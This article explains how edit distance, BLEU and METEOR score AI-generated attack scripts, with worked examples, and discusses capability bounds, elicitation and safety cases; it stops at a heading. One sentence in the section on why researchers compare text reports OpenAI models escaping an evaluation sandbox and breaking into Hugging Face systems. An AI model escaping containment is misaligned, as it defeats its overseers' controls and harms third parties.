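# Edit distance, BLEU and METEOR as evidence of offensive-code capability in AI cyber evaluations

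## What a cyber capability evaluation claims, and what a reference answer is

Offensive code is written to attack a computer system or test its security. Large language models can write it from a description in ordinary English, and the researchers who build these models often grade the output by comparing it with a stored answer. *RedShell* (Bessa, Trindade and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to evaluate a model that writes attack scripts in PowerShell, a command language that comes with Microsoft Windows. On average, the generated scripts were more than 50% similar to the stored ones by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, and more than 40% similar by METEOR, a machine translation metric that matches words between the two texts. What can a reader conclude from these scores about the model's abilities, and about what an attacker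 could do with it?

### Who tests AI systems for offensive code

Much offensive code has a lawful use. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems with permission and find the weak points before an intruder does. *Towards Automated Pentesting with Large Language Models* (Bessa, Claro and colleagues, 2026) explains that a penetration test goes further than a vulnerability assessment because the testers exploit the flaws they find, which shows them what a real attacker could achieve. The work takes time and expertise, and Bessa, Claro and colleagues built RedShell to save testers some of both. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* (Liguori, Improta and colleagues, 2022) describes another use, the proof-of-concept attack, which shows how serious a software flaw is and gives the vendor a reason to fix it.

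Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a different worry about the same skill, because their users include people who have no client and no permission. They run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, and use the results when deciding about release and safeguards. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, frames the question as what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. On that view, an impressive skill is dangerous only when it weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm.

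According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of that industry body has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The frameworks set thresholds, such as a model letting a novice carry out a sophisticated attack, and a developer whose model crosses one must test further or add safeguards. Writing malicious code is one of the skills that evaluators examine. One difficulty in all of this testing is that a model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the owner who wants to patch it.

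Governments also run cyber capability evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. This measures the work a model completes, without comparing its output to a stored text.

### Description, reference and output

A test of a code generator consists of many items, each with a description and a reference. The description is a sentence or two in English about what the code should do. The reference is the stored answer that evaluators compare with the model's output.

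In *The Power of Words*, Liguori, Marescalco and colleagues (2024) assembled the collection that RedShell builds on. They gathered 1,127 PowerShell commands from public libraries of security tests and from hacking wikis, and paired each command with a description. Where a source gave only the name of an attack technique, they wrote out what the command does. They split the pairs at random, using 80% to train their models, 10% to tune the settings and 10%, roughly 113 pairs, for the test. In the test, the model writes a command from a description, and software compares that command with the reference.

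The software computes an overlap metric, a score for how much text an output shares with its reference. One such metric, edit-distance similarity, divides the number of single-character changes needed to turn the output into the reference by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from one. BLEU, which like METEOR comes from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that two texts share. Exact match, the strictest of these metrics, is 1 if the output and reference are identical and 0 otherwise.

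A reference records one person's way of writing a command, and there are usually others. The PowerShell collection has 1,121 distinct commands but only 1,077 distinct descriptions, so some descriptions must be paired with more than one command. Either those tasks have several good answers or the descriptions are too vague to single one out. In both cases, a model could give a reasonable answer and still lose marks for its wording.

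### Four properties of an output

A harmless script shows what a similarity score can miss. Suppose the description is for a command that counts the lines in notes.txt, and the reference is `(Get-Content notes.txt).Count`. Here are three outputs a model might produce.

| Output | Edit-distance similarity | Does it parse? | Does it count the lines of notes.txt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(Get-Content notes.txt.Count` | 0.97 | No | No |
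| `(Get-Content votes.txt).Count` | 0.97 | Yes | No |
| `@(gc notes.txt).Length` | 0.41 | Yes | Yes |

The script in the top row is missing a bracket, so PowerShell rejects it without running any of it. In the middle row, one wrong letter makes the script point to a different file. The script in the bottom row uses a built-in abbreviation for the same command and a different word for the size of a list. It works, but its score is less than half that of the two scripts that fail.

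Resemblance to the reference is therefore a separate property. We can use it to answer the other questions only when the output matches the reference exactly, because the output will then do whatever the reference does on the same machine.

An output parses if it obeys the grammar of its language, which a program can check without running the code. In the first RedShell paper, Bessa and colleagues used a Microsoft checker that found parse errors in fewer than 10% of the outputs. A script that fails this check cannot run, but passing is weak evidence of anything beyond valid syntax. An earlier study of metrics by Liguori and colleagues found that most of the snippets human reviewers judged to be wrong still compiled.

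Functional correctness means that the code does what its description asks when someone runs it, and evaluators usually check it with tests. For the line counter, a tester could supply a file of seven lines and see whether the script returns 7. For semantic correctness, human reviewers read the code and decide whether it does what its description asks. RedShell instead defines semantic correctness as the average text similarity between outputs and references, and by that definition the working line counter would be less correct than either of the broken ones. In their second paper, Bessa and colleagues still put similarity under the semantic heading, but they treat functional correctness separately and run some of the code to check it.

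Evaluators can also run both the output and its reference and compare the system events each causes. Behavioural overlap is the extent to which those events match. Liguori and colleagues made this kind of comparison for PowerShell, using events in the file system, the network and the Windows registry. Behavioural overlap is a better guide to function than text comparison, but it can still be wrong about whether an output works. For example, the script that opens votes.txt causes nearly the same events as its reference, because each is one program reading one text file, but it returns the wrong number.

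The last property is success on a real target. A line counter that works on its author's laptop may fail on another computer because the file doesn't exist, the user lacks permission to read it, or an administrator has blocked scripts. Offensive code faces these obstacles too, along with people and software trying to stop it. Even elaborate evaluations have trouble testing for success under these conditions. The Frontier Model Forum notes that cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which evaluators let AI agents attempt whole attacks, may contain no defenders. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's caution that its evidence leaves open how AI cyber capabilities would perform against defended enterprise systems.

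### Two meanings of "certify"

Certifying a model's capability can mean supporting a lower bound, the claim that the model can do at least this much, or an upper bound, the claim that it can do no more than this. OpenAI made both kinds of claim in one sentence of the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document released with the model in mid-2026. The lower bound was that the models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits. In testing, they could not carry out a complete attack on a hardened target by themselves, and OpenAI linked this to its judgement that they fell short of the highest risk level in its framework, which is an upper bound.

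These claims need different evidence. One working line counter proves that a model can write a line counter, at least sometimes, but a hundred broken ones do not prove that it can't, because a better prompt or one more attempt might have succeeded. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make, with tools, prompting, training and repeated attempts, to bring out a model's best performance. The amount of elicitation can change the result a good deal. AISI describes an agent's capability as a curve that depends on how much computing the agent may use during the test. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, the reported score is only a lower bound. *Frontier Lag* (2026) applies the same reasoning to published research, treating a capability claim that omits the elicitation behind it as a claim about one test configuration.

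Developers sometimes use "upper bound" more loosely. In an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. Such a test shows only the best result the evaluators obtained. To claim that the model can do no more, they also have to argue that nobody else will get a much better result.

That further argument matters most when a developer decides whether to release a model. A high lower bound can justify adding safeguards because it shows a danger exists. Releasing a model without safeguards requires some assurance that it isn't dangerous. A mistake may be hard to undo, because a developer cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out what this assurance would involve. A safety case is a structured argument that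 the risk from a system is acceptable, and theirs is an inability argument, which holds that the system cannot do the harmful thing even without safeguards. The developer picks tasks that stand in for real attacks and shows that the model performs below a set level on them. The developer must then defend the claims that failure on these tasks implies inability in the real world and that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model. *Safety Cases* (2024) makes the second claim concrete by requiring that the model still fail after training aimed at the tasks.

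Nobody has a rule for when elicitation is enough. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that there will always be some way left to improve a model's performance. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating evaluation results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin above them. An upper bound on capability therefore always has to be argued for, and the strength of the argument depends heavily on whether the tasks measure the right thing.

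### Why researchers compare text

Researchers mostly adopted text comparison for offensive code while building tools for security testers, not to decide whether to release a model. They wanted to know which of several models wrote the better scripts, and text comparison is attractive for that purpose.

One advantage of an overlap metric is that it takes little labour, because it needs only the reference answer, which the dataset already contains. *Automating the Correctness Assessment of AI-generated Code for Security Contexts* (Cotroneo, Foggia and colleagues, 2023) describes human review as slow and subjective, and as work for people who know both the language and the purpose of the code. Automated tests also take labour, because somebody has to write them for every item.

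Automatic scoring is also repeatable. Two reviewers may disagree about a snippet, but the same software always gives the same pair of texts the same score. A new team can therefore compare its results with published ones, as RedShell did by taking its ChatGPT 3.5 scores from the earlier PowerShell study. This works only if both teams use the same software. The two studies used different implementations of BLEU, so part of any gap between their BLEU scores could come from the calculation.

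A third attraction of text comparison is that it works on very short outputs as readily as on long ones. In the assembly dataset that Liguori and colleagues used to study metrics, snippets average fewer than five tokens (roughly, words or symbols). Many are pieces of a larger program and will not run alone. To check how assembly fragments behave, Cotroneo and colleagues had to build a tool that wraps each one in a complete program and adds a destination for any jump that leads outside the fragment.

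Finally, comparing texts avoids the need to run malware. An offensive script may delete files, change security settings or contact other machines, and whatever it leaves behind can spoil the next test. Liguori and colleagues ran their PowerShell outputs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and reset it each time. The hazard grows with more capable systems. According to CSIS, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

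These reasons all concern cost, convenience and safety, not whether code with a higher score is more likely to work. People who use the metrics often acknowledge this. In the first RedShell paper, Bessa and colleagues list the lack of a functional evaluation as a potential threat to the validity of their results.

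## How edit distance, BLEU and METEOR turn two texts into a score

One line of Python can show how each overlap metric works. Liguori and colleagues' study of metrics used the description "check if count modulo 2 is different from zero", which means checking if count is odd. Suppose the reference is the usual way to write this, and two models produce candidates A and B.

| | Code | If count is 7 | If count is 8 |
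|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | `if count % 2 != 0:` | True | False |
| Candidate A | `if count % 2 == 0:` | False | True |
| Candidate B | `if count % 2:` | True | False |

The `%` sign gives the remainder after division, `!=` means "is not equal to" and `==` means "is equal to". Candidate A therefore picks out the even numbers, which is the opposite of the task. Candidate B has no comparison, but Python treats a remainder of 0 as false and a remainder of 1 as true, so B picks out the same whole numbers as the reference.

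Edit distance, BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L all give A the higher score. These candidates are hand-picked, so they cannot show how often a metric ranks a wrong answer above a right one.

### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. Trying every possible sequence of changes would take far too long, so programs use dynamic programming, which solves smaller versions of the problem first and builds the full answer from them.

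Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i characters of the output and the first j characters of the reference. When one of the two is empty, the only option is to delete or insert everything, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Every other value is the smallest of three numbers:

- D(i−1, j) + 1, which deletes a character from the output
- D(i, j−1) + 1, which inserts a character from the reference
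- D(i−1, j−1) + s, where s is 0 if the i-th character of the output equals the j-th character of the reference, and 1 if the program has to substitute one for the other

Candidate A differs from the reference only where it has `==` in place of `!=`. For those two characters, the table looks like this:

| | (empty) | `!` | `=` |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| `=` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `=` | 2 | 2 | 1 |

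The bottom right cell contains the edit distance, which is 1. The table for the two complete lines has 19 rows and 19 columns, and its bottom right cell also contains 1.

Evaluators then convert this count into a similarity, for which Naik (2024), in *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, gives the usual formula:

edit-distance similarity = 1 − (edit distance ÷ length of the longer text)

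The reference and candidate A both have 18 characters, counting spaces, and differ in one, so A scores 1 − 1/18 = 0.94. Candidate B has 13 characters and needs five insertions (a space, `!`, `=`, another space and `0`), so it scores 1 − 5/18 = 0.72.

Naik treats this number as a proxy for editing effort, the work a programmer would need to do to turn the output into the reference. This is sensible, since A is one substitution away from the reference. But the programmer would first have to notice that A is wrong, and B needs no editing.

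The formula also gives each mistake less weight as the text gets longer. One wrong character lowers A's score by about 0.06. In a 180-character command, it would lower the score by less than 0.01, although it could break the command just as thoroughly.

The choice of divisor matters when an output is longer than its reference. If a 25-character output is 15 changes away from a 10-character reference, dividing the distance by the longer length gives a similarity of 0.40, while dividing by the reference's length gives −0.50. In the first RedShell paper, Bessa and colleagues write that they rescaled the distance to run from 0 to 1, but they do not give the divisor.

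### BLEU

BLEU compares tokens instead of characters, so a program must first split each text into tokens. If it splits at the spaces, the reference has six tokens: `if`, `count`, `%`, `2`, `!=` and `0:`. Candidate A also has six, and candidate B has four, ending with `2:`.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. BLEU-4, the most common version, uses runs of one to four tokens. For each length, it computes precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference.

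A model could score high on simple precision by repeating one common word, so BLEU clips the count, crediting an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. In *Source code for nltk.translate.bleu_score*, part of the Python language-processing toolkit NLTK, Lee, Li and colleagues give the example of an output that consists of the word "the" seven times. One of their references, "the cat is on the mat", contains "the" twice, so clipping lowers the precision from 7/7 to 2/7.

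These are the clipped precisions for the two candidates:

| Length of run | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 5/6 | 3/4 |
| 2 tokens | 3/5 | 2/3 |
| 3 tokens | 2/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 tokens | 1/3 | 0/1 |

BLEU combines the four precisions with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the fourth root. For A, the product is 5/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, and its fourth root is 0.54. For B, the zero in the last row makes the product zero, even though B does slightly better than A on runs of two tokens and equally well on runs of three.

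Precision on its own would favour an output that stops early, because a short text has fewer chances to go wrong. BLEU therefore multiplies the mean by a brevity penalty. If c is the number of tokens in the output and r the number in the reference, the penalty is 1 when c is greater than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. The full formula is:

BLEU-4 = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ to p₄ are the four precisions. Candidate A is as long as the reference, so its penalty is e⁰ = 1 and its score stays at 0.54. Candidate B gets a penalty of e^(1 − 6/4) = 0.61, which makes no difference because its mean is already zero.

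In the first RedShell paper, Bessa and colleagues say that BLEU penalises outputs that are longer than their references. The standard brevity penalty applies to shorter outputs, as Liguori and colleagues describe it and the NLTK code implements it. Longer outputs can still score lower, because each extra token that isn't in the reference reduces precision. Bessa and colleagues computed BLEU with code from CodeXGLUE, a Microsoft benchmark for programming tasks. If that code follows the standard definition, the mistake is only in their description and doesn't affect their scores.

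Suppose a model writes `if count % 2 != 0: print(count)`, which is the reference followed by an instruction to print the number. The extra token lowers its precisions to 6/7, 5/6, 4/5 and 3/4. The fourth root of their product, 3/7, gives a BLEU score of 0.81. If another model stops early and writes `if count % 2 !=`, all of its precisions are 1, but its brevity penalty of e^(1 − 6/5) lowers the score to 0.82. The two scores are nearly equal, although Python would run the first line and reject the second as a syntax error.

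### Smoothing and short outputs

Candidate B's BLEU score is zero because no run of four tokens in it matches the reference. In *METEOR*, Banerjee and Lavie (2005) criticized BLEU for this, among other things, and wrote that its scores for single sentences can be "meaningless". They added that BLEU's designers meant it for whole test sets, where at least a few long runs nearly always match.

Researchers who want a BLEU score for every output usually apply smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small positive number. There are several ways to do this. The NLTK code offers seven, and three of them give these results:

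| Smoothing | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 0 |
| Treat a zero count as 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Treat the first zero count as one half | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Add 1 to both parts of every fraction after the first | 0.64 | 0.40 |

For example, treating B's zero as 0.1 makes the product 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 0.025. The fourth root is 0.40, and the brevity penalty lowers it to 0.24. Readers of a paper that reports "BLEU-4" need to know which of these rules the researchers applied, because candidate B can score anything from 0 to 0.40.

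Smoothing can also change a score when none of the match counts is zero. Lee and colleagues give an 18-word English sentence that shares at least one run of every length BLEU counts with its reference. It scores 0.41 without smoothing and as much as 0.49 with it.

Very short outputs can also get misleading BLEU-4 scores. The line `i += 1`, which adds one to a number, has only three tokens, so it contains no run of four. With NLTK's default settings, an exact copy of that line scores practically zero. NLTK has an option that corrects this, but users have to switch it on. Naik writes that whenever an output is identical to its reference, every other metric also reaches its highest value. Whether this is true depends on the software, which matters most for very short snippets like those in the assembly dataset.

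### One score for a whole test

Papers usually report one BLEU score for a whole test set, calculated in one of two ways. The original method adds up the matching n-grams across all the outputs, divides by the total number of n-grams, and calculates BLEU once from the pooled counts. The alternative is to calculate BLEU for each output and average the scores.

If candidates A and B form a two-item test set, pooling their counts gives precisions of 8/10, 5/8, 3/6 and 1/4. The product of these is 1/16, and its fourth root is 0.5. The outputs have 10 tokens in total and the references have 12, so the brevity penalty is e^(1 − 12/10) = 0.82 and the pooled score is 0.41. Averaging the separate scores of 0.54 and 0 gives 0.27.

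Pooling doesn't always give a higher score than averaging. In an example from Lee and colleagues, two sentences score 0.59 when pooled and 0.62 when averaged. A pooled score also hides the individual outputs' scores, so a reader couldn't tell from 0.41 that one of the two lines scored zero.

### METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie designed METEOR to fix what they saw as BLEU's weaknesses. They wanted a metric that matched individual words explicitly and measured recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. BLEU doesn't measure recall directly, and they thought its brevity penalty was a poor substitute.

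METEOR first aligns the two texts, pairing each token in the output with at most one token in the reference. It pairs identical tokens, then leftover tokens that share a stem, such as "computers" and "computer", and finally synonyms, using the dictionary database WordNet. When several alignments pair equally many tokens, METEOR chooses the one with the fewest crossings. A crossing is two pairs that appear in opposite orders in the two texts.

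From the alignment, METEOR calculates precision P, the share of the output's tokens that have a partner, and recall R, the share of the reference's tokens that have one. It combines them in a weighted mean:

F = 10PR ÷ (R + 9P)

This mean gives recall nine times the weight of precision. METEOR then applies a penalty for scrambled or interrupted text. It groups the paired tokens into as few chunks as possible, where a chunk is a run of tokens that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. The penalty and the final score are:

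penalty = 0.5 × (chunks ÷ matches)³

METEOR = F × (1 − penalty)

Candidate A shares five of its six tokens with the reference, so P, R and F are all 5/6. The mismatched `==` splits the matches into two chunks, `if count % 2` and `0:`. The penalty is 0.5 × (2/5)³ = 0.032, and the score is 0.833 × 0.968 = 0.81.

Candidate B has three matches, because `2:` is not the same token as `2`. Its precision is 3/4 and its recall is 3/6, so F is 3.75 ÷ 7.25 = 0.517. The matches form a single chunk, so the penalty is 0.5 × (1/3)³ = 0.019 and the score is 0.517 × 0.981 = 0.51. If precision and recall had equal weight, F would be 0.60. Favoring recall suits translation, where a missing word often means missing information, but in code it lowers the score of a shorter program that does the same thing.

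METEOR's rules for matching words also suit English better than code. Suppose a model writes `if counts % 2 != 0:` where the reference has `count`. The two words share a stem, so all six tokens match in one chunk and the line scores 0.998. But in Python they are different variables, and the line will fail if the program hasn't defined `counts`. The name `number` would get the same score, because WordNet lists "number" as a synonym of "count". NLTK's version of METEOR also converts everything to lower case before comparing words. This does little harm in PowerShell, which mostly ignores case, but Python treats `Count` and `count` as different variables.

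An exact copy never scores 1 on METEOR, because it always has at least one chunk and so incurs some penalty. The penalty is negligible for a six-token line, but for a one-word line such as `pass`, the Python instruction to do nothing, it is 0.5, so a perfect copy scores 0.5.

Offensive-code studies often report ROUGE-L alongside METEOR. Lin's *ROUGE* proposed it for judging summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. Precision is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the output, and recall is its length divided by that of the reference. Candidate A shares a sequence of five tokens with the reference, so its precision, recall and combined score are all 5/6, or 0.83. Liguori and colleagues report the same figure for their example. Candidate B shares three, so its precision is 3/4, its recall is 3/6, and its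 combined score is 0.60 when the two have equal weight.

### Why the same metric can give different scores

Two research teams can both report METEOR or BLEU and still have calculated different things. The split into tokens is one reason. Suppose a program treats the colon as a separate token instead of leaving it attached to the text before it. The candidates' scores change as follows:

| Metric | A, split at spaces | B, split at spaces | A, colon separate | B, colon separate |
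|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit-distance similarity | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| METEOR | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| BLEU-4, unsmoothed | 0.54 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Candidate B's BLEU score rises from 0 to 0.47 because `if count % 2` is now a run of four tokens that it shares with the reference. Its precisions become 5/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, with a brevity penalty of e^(1 − 7/5) = 0.67. Candidate A still has the higher score on every metric, but the BLEU gap has almost disappeared. Edit distance doesn't use tokens, so its scores stay the same.

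Spacing can have an even larger effect. Python treats `if count%2!=0:` exactly like the reference, but if the scoring program splits text at spaces, that line has only two tokens, and only `if` matches. Its METEOR score is then 0.09. Its edit-distance similarity is 0.78, because the only difference is four missing spaces.

Liguori et al. and Bessa et al. both calculated METEOR with a Hugging Face Python library that calls NLTK. If a recent release of NLTK is installed, the library first splits the text with a tokeniser for English prose, which separates punctuation such as the final colon. With older releases, it passes the unsplit text to NLTK, which does the splitting. The same instruction can therefore get different scores on two computers that have different releases of NLTK.

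The name METEOR also covers several formulas. Liguori and colleagues cite *Meteor* (Lavie and Agarwal, 2007), which announced a release with improved parameters. Krishna cites the same paper in *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score*, the code that the Hugging Face library runs. But the default settings in that code reproduce the 2005 formula, which weights recall over precision by nine to one and has a maximum penalty of one half. A later version by Denkowski and Lavie (2011) matches paraphrases as well as single words, and distinguishes words that carry content from words that serve mainly as grammar. Its scores aren't comparable with those from NLTK.

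Two METEOR implementations can use the same formula but align the words differently. Banerjee and Lavie choose the alignment with the fewest crossings. Krishna describes the same rule in the documentation for the NLTK code, but the code works backwards through both texts and takes the first match it finds. This usually makes no difference, but it does when a token occurs more than once, as variable names often do. For example, suppose the reference is `x = x + 1` and the output is `x = 1`. The original rule pairs the output's `x` with the first `x` in the reference, which gives two chunks and a score of 0.53. The NLTK code pairs it with the second `x`, which gives three chunks and a score of 0.31.

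Banerjee and Lavie also differ from the Hugging Face library in how they calculate METEOR for a test set. They pool the counts from all outputs, as BLEU does, while the library averages the outputs' scores. For candidates A and B, the two methods agree to within 0.01.

Scores from different papers can therefore be compared fairly only if the software, version, tokeniser and smoothing all match. The first RedShell paper and the metrics study by Liguori and colleagues name the same packages for edit distance, METEOR and ROUGE-L. For BLEU, however, Liguori and colleagues used NLTK, while Bessa and colleagues used CodeXGLUE. One smoothing rule can move a BLEU score by 0.08, so a gap of that size between two papers may not reflect any difference between the models.

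### What the formulas leave out

Better software would make the scores more consistent, but it would not put candidate B above candidate A, because none of these formulas uses the value of `count`. Edit distance uses characters and their order. BLEU uses sequences of up to four tokens and gives a matching sequence the same credit wherever it occurs. METEOR uses pairs of matching words and the breaks between them. Each metric treats the change from `!=` to `==` as one small difference among many matches, although the change reverses the result for every input. Running the code once with `count` set to 7 would expose the mistake.

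The same is true of program state, the values a program holds in memory when it reaches a line. The reference fails if no earlier line has created `count`, but an exact copy of it would still get a perfect edit-distance score.

The metrics also don't account for the environment the code runs in, such as the computer, operating system and language version. For example, `7 / 2` gives 3 in Python 2 and 3.5 in Python 3. If the output and the reference both contain this expression, it matches exactly, whichever result the user needed.

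Edit distance, BLEU and METEOR don't measure a program's effects, such as the files it changes or the messages it sends. Among newer metrics, CodeBLEU adds grammatical structure and data flow between variables, CrystalBLEU ignores the most common n-grams, and chrF compares characters, but all three still take only the text of the two programs as input.

BLEU and METEOR can both compare an output with several references, which offers a remedy for their treatment of candidate B. With `if count % 2:` as a second reference, B would score 1 on BLEU and 0.99 on METEOR, while A's scores would not change. But the offensive-code datasets store one reference per item, and to add more, someone would have to think of the other correct answers in advance. Even a one-line test for odd numbers has several, including `if count % 2 == 1:` and `if count & 1:`. A longer script combines many such choices, so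 the number of correct versions soon exceeds what anyone could write down.

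## What translation research validated these metrics for

A sentence usually has many good translations, and the references rarely include them all. Translation researchers faced this problem before code researchers did, and they dealt with it by scoring whole translation systems and paying little attention to the scores of single sentences. Most of the evidence for BLEU and METEOR comes from scoring whole systems.

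### A substitute for slow human judges

In *BLEU* (2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed an automatic score for machine translation. Developers changed their systems daily, but a human evaluation could take weeks or months. The score would let developers "weed out bad ideas from good ideas" in the meantime.

"BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" tested the metric on Chinese-to-English translations by three commercial programs and two people, one of whom was a native speaker of neither language. The BLEU scores covered about 500 sentences from news stories, with two reference translations for each. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rated the translations of 50 of those sentences from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good).

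The translation programs scored 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09 on BLEU, and the human translators scored 0.19 and 0.26. BLEU's correlation with the average ratings was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers, where 1 is a perfect rising line and 0 is no linear relationship. Both correlations are high, but they come from only five points, and the wide gap between the programs and the human translators makes a high correlation easier to get.

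The scores also can't be read as fixed grades, because they depend on the number of reference translations. For the same work, the better human translator scored 0.26 with two references and 0.35 with four.

Papineni and colleagues wrote that BLEU has to match human judgement only when averaged over a whole corpus, or collection of texts. A system that writes "East Asian economy" scores lower if every reference translation says "economy of East Asia". They expected such chance differences in wording to cancel out when systems were compared, because every system is scored against the same references, which come from several translators with different styles.

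In their data, the two best programs were only 0.01 apart on BLEU. When the researchers split the test into 20 blocks of 25 sentences, each program's score varied between blocks with a standard deviation of at least 0.02, twice the gap. Averaging 20 blocks divides this random variation by the square root of 20, leaving about 0.005, which is small enough to detect the gap. But averaging reduces only random error. If a system consistently words things differently from the references, its score is lowered in every block, and a longer test won't correct that.

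### METEOR on corpora and on single sentences

Banerjee and Lavie tested METEOR on data from a 2003 US government evaluation, in which two judges had rated each translation for fluency and for how much of the meaning it kept. For seven Chinese-to-English systems, each translating 920 sentences, they calculated the correlation between each metric's score for a system and that system's average rating:

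| Metric | Correlation across seven systems |
|---|---|
| Precision of single words | 0.752 |
| BLEU | 0.817 |
| Recall of single words | 0.941 |
| METEOR | 0.964 |

Recall alone gives most of METEOR's advantage over BLEU. The word order penalty and the extra weight on recall add only about 0.02.

Agreement was much weaker on single sentences. Within each system's output, the correlation between a sentence's METEOR score and the judges' rating of it averaged 0.331 for Chinese and 0.347 for Arabic. Some of this weakness arose because the judges often disagreed about individual sentences. Normalising their ratings to reduce that noise raised the averages to 0.365 and 0.403.

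Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for. By that measure, METEOR accounts for 93% of the variation in ratings between the Chinese systems, but the best of the sentence-level averages corresponds to only 16%. Banerjee and Lavie gave no sentence-level figure for BLEU, because they thought the comparison would be unfair to it.

### Better scores without better translations

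Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. BLEU ignores where in a sentence a matching run of words occurs. They could therefore cut an 18-token machine translation wherever two neighbouring words did not appear side by side in any reference, then reorder the pieces. At least 40,320 orderings score no lower than the original, including the one they give as an example, which is gibberish.

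They also found real cases in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, where the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. In a sentence about an Iranian official and a conference, that entry used "will not attend" where a reference translation used "would boycott". The judges gave its sentence fours and fives. The entry that came second on BLEU matched about as many runs of words in the same sentence, but it left out the boycott, and the judges gave it twos and threes.

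The entry the judges rated highest was unusual because English speakers had produced it by choosing among machine-translated phrases and editing the result. Across all seven entries, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in ratings of how well the translations preserved meaning, compared with 87% without the top-rated one. The other six were all the same type of statistical system, trained on the same texts, and their developers had tuned most of them to raise BLEU.

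Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared Systran, a translator built on hand-written rules, with statistical systems. They trained one of these on so little data that its BLEU score was only slightly higher than Systran's. Ratings by three judges of translations of 300 French sentences showed that BLEU had greatly underestimated Systran. BLEU could likewise underestimate a general-purpose chatbot when comparing it with a model trained on a particular set of commands, since only the trained model has had a chance to learn how that set's authors write.

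In *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, Reiter (2018) collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers to find out how general such failures were. Reiter compared BLEU to a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as using the amount of virus in the blood to judge whether an AIDS drug helps patients live longer. Doctors can rely on a surrogate only if studies show that it predicts the outcome. Reiter borrowed thresholds from a German health institute, which treats correlations of 0.70 to 0.85 as medium and anything above that as high.

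Most correlations for whole translation systems reached at least the medium level. Correlations were poor for single texts and for programs that generate text for purposes other than translation. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU to diagnose problems while developing a translation system, but not to evaluate individual texts or systems outside translation.

Even within translation, the results were unstable. For German-to-English news, the correlation was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. Only one of the 34 papers compared systems' BLEU scores with success at a task, the closest equivalent in this literature to running a program, and all the correlations it reported were low or negative.

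### How outliers inflate a correlation

One very bad system can make a metric look reliable, because almost any metric will rank it last. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, measured this effect with results from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They removed systems whose human ratings were far from the median and recalculated the correlations between metric scores and human ratings. The table includes TER, a relative of edit distance that counts the insertions, deletions, substitutions and phrase moves needed to turn a translation into its reference.

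| Language pair | BLEU, all systems | BLEU, no outliers | TER, all systems | TER, no outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| English to Kazakh | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| Gujarati to English | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The Gujarati figures went up because the metrics had overrated the outlier. For some other language pairs, removing outliers made little difference.

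Researchers usually want to know which of two systems is better, so Mathur and colleagues also examined 1,362 pairs of systems. Papers often report gains of one or two points on BLEU's 100-point scale, but human judges confirmed gains of that size only about half the time. Even when the gap was three to five points, the judges found about a quarter of the pairs similar in quality. Mathur and colleagues recommended that researchers stop using BLEU and TER and support small gains on any metric with human evaluation.

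WMT's own metrics researchers soon gave the same advice. Freitag, Rei and colleagues (2022) included "Stop Using BLEU" in the subtitle of *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task*. They compared metrics with expert ratings of news, social media, e-commerce and chat translations, and favoured neural metrics, which use trained networks to score a translation.

### The evidence in 2025

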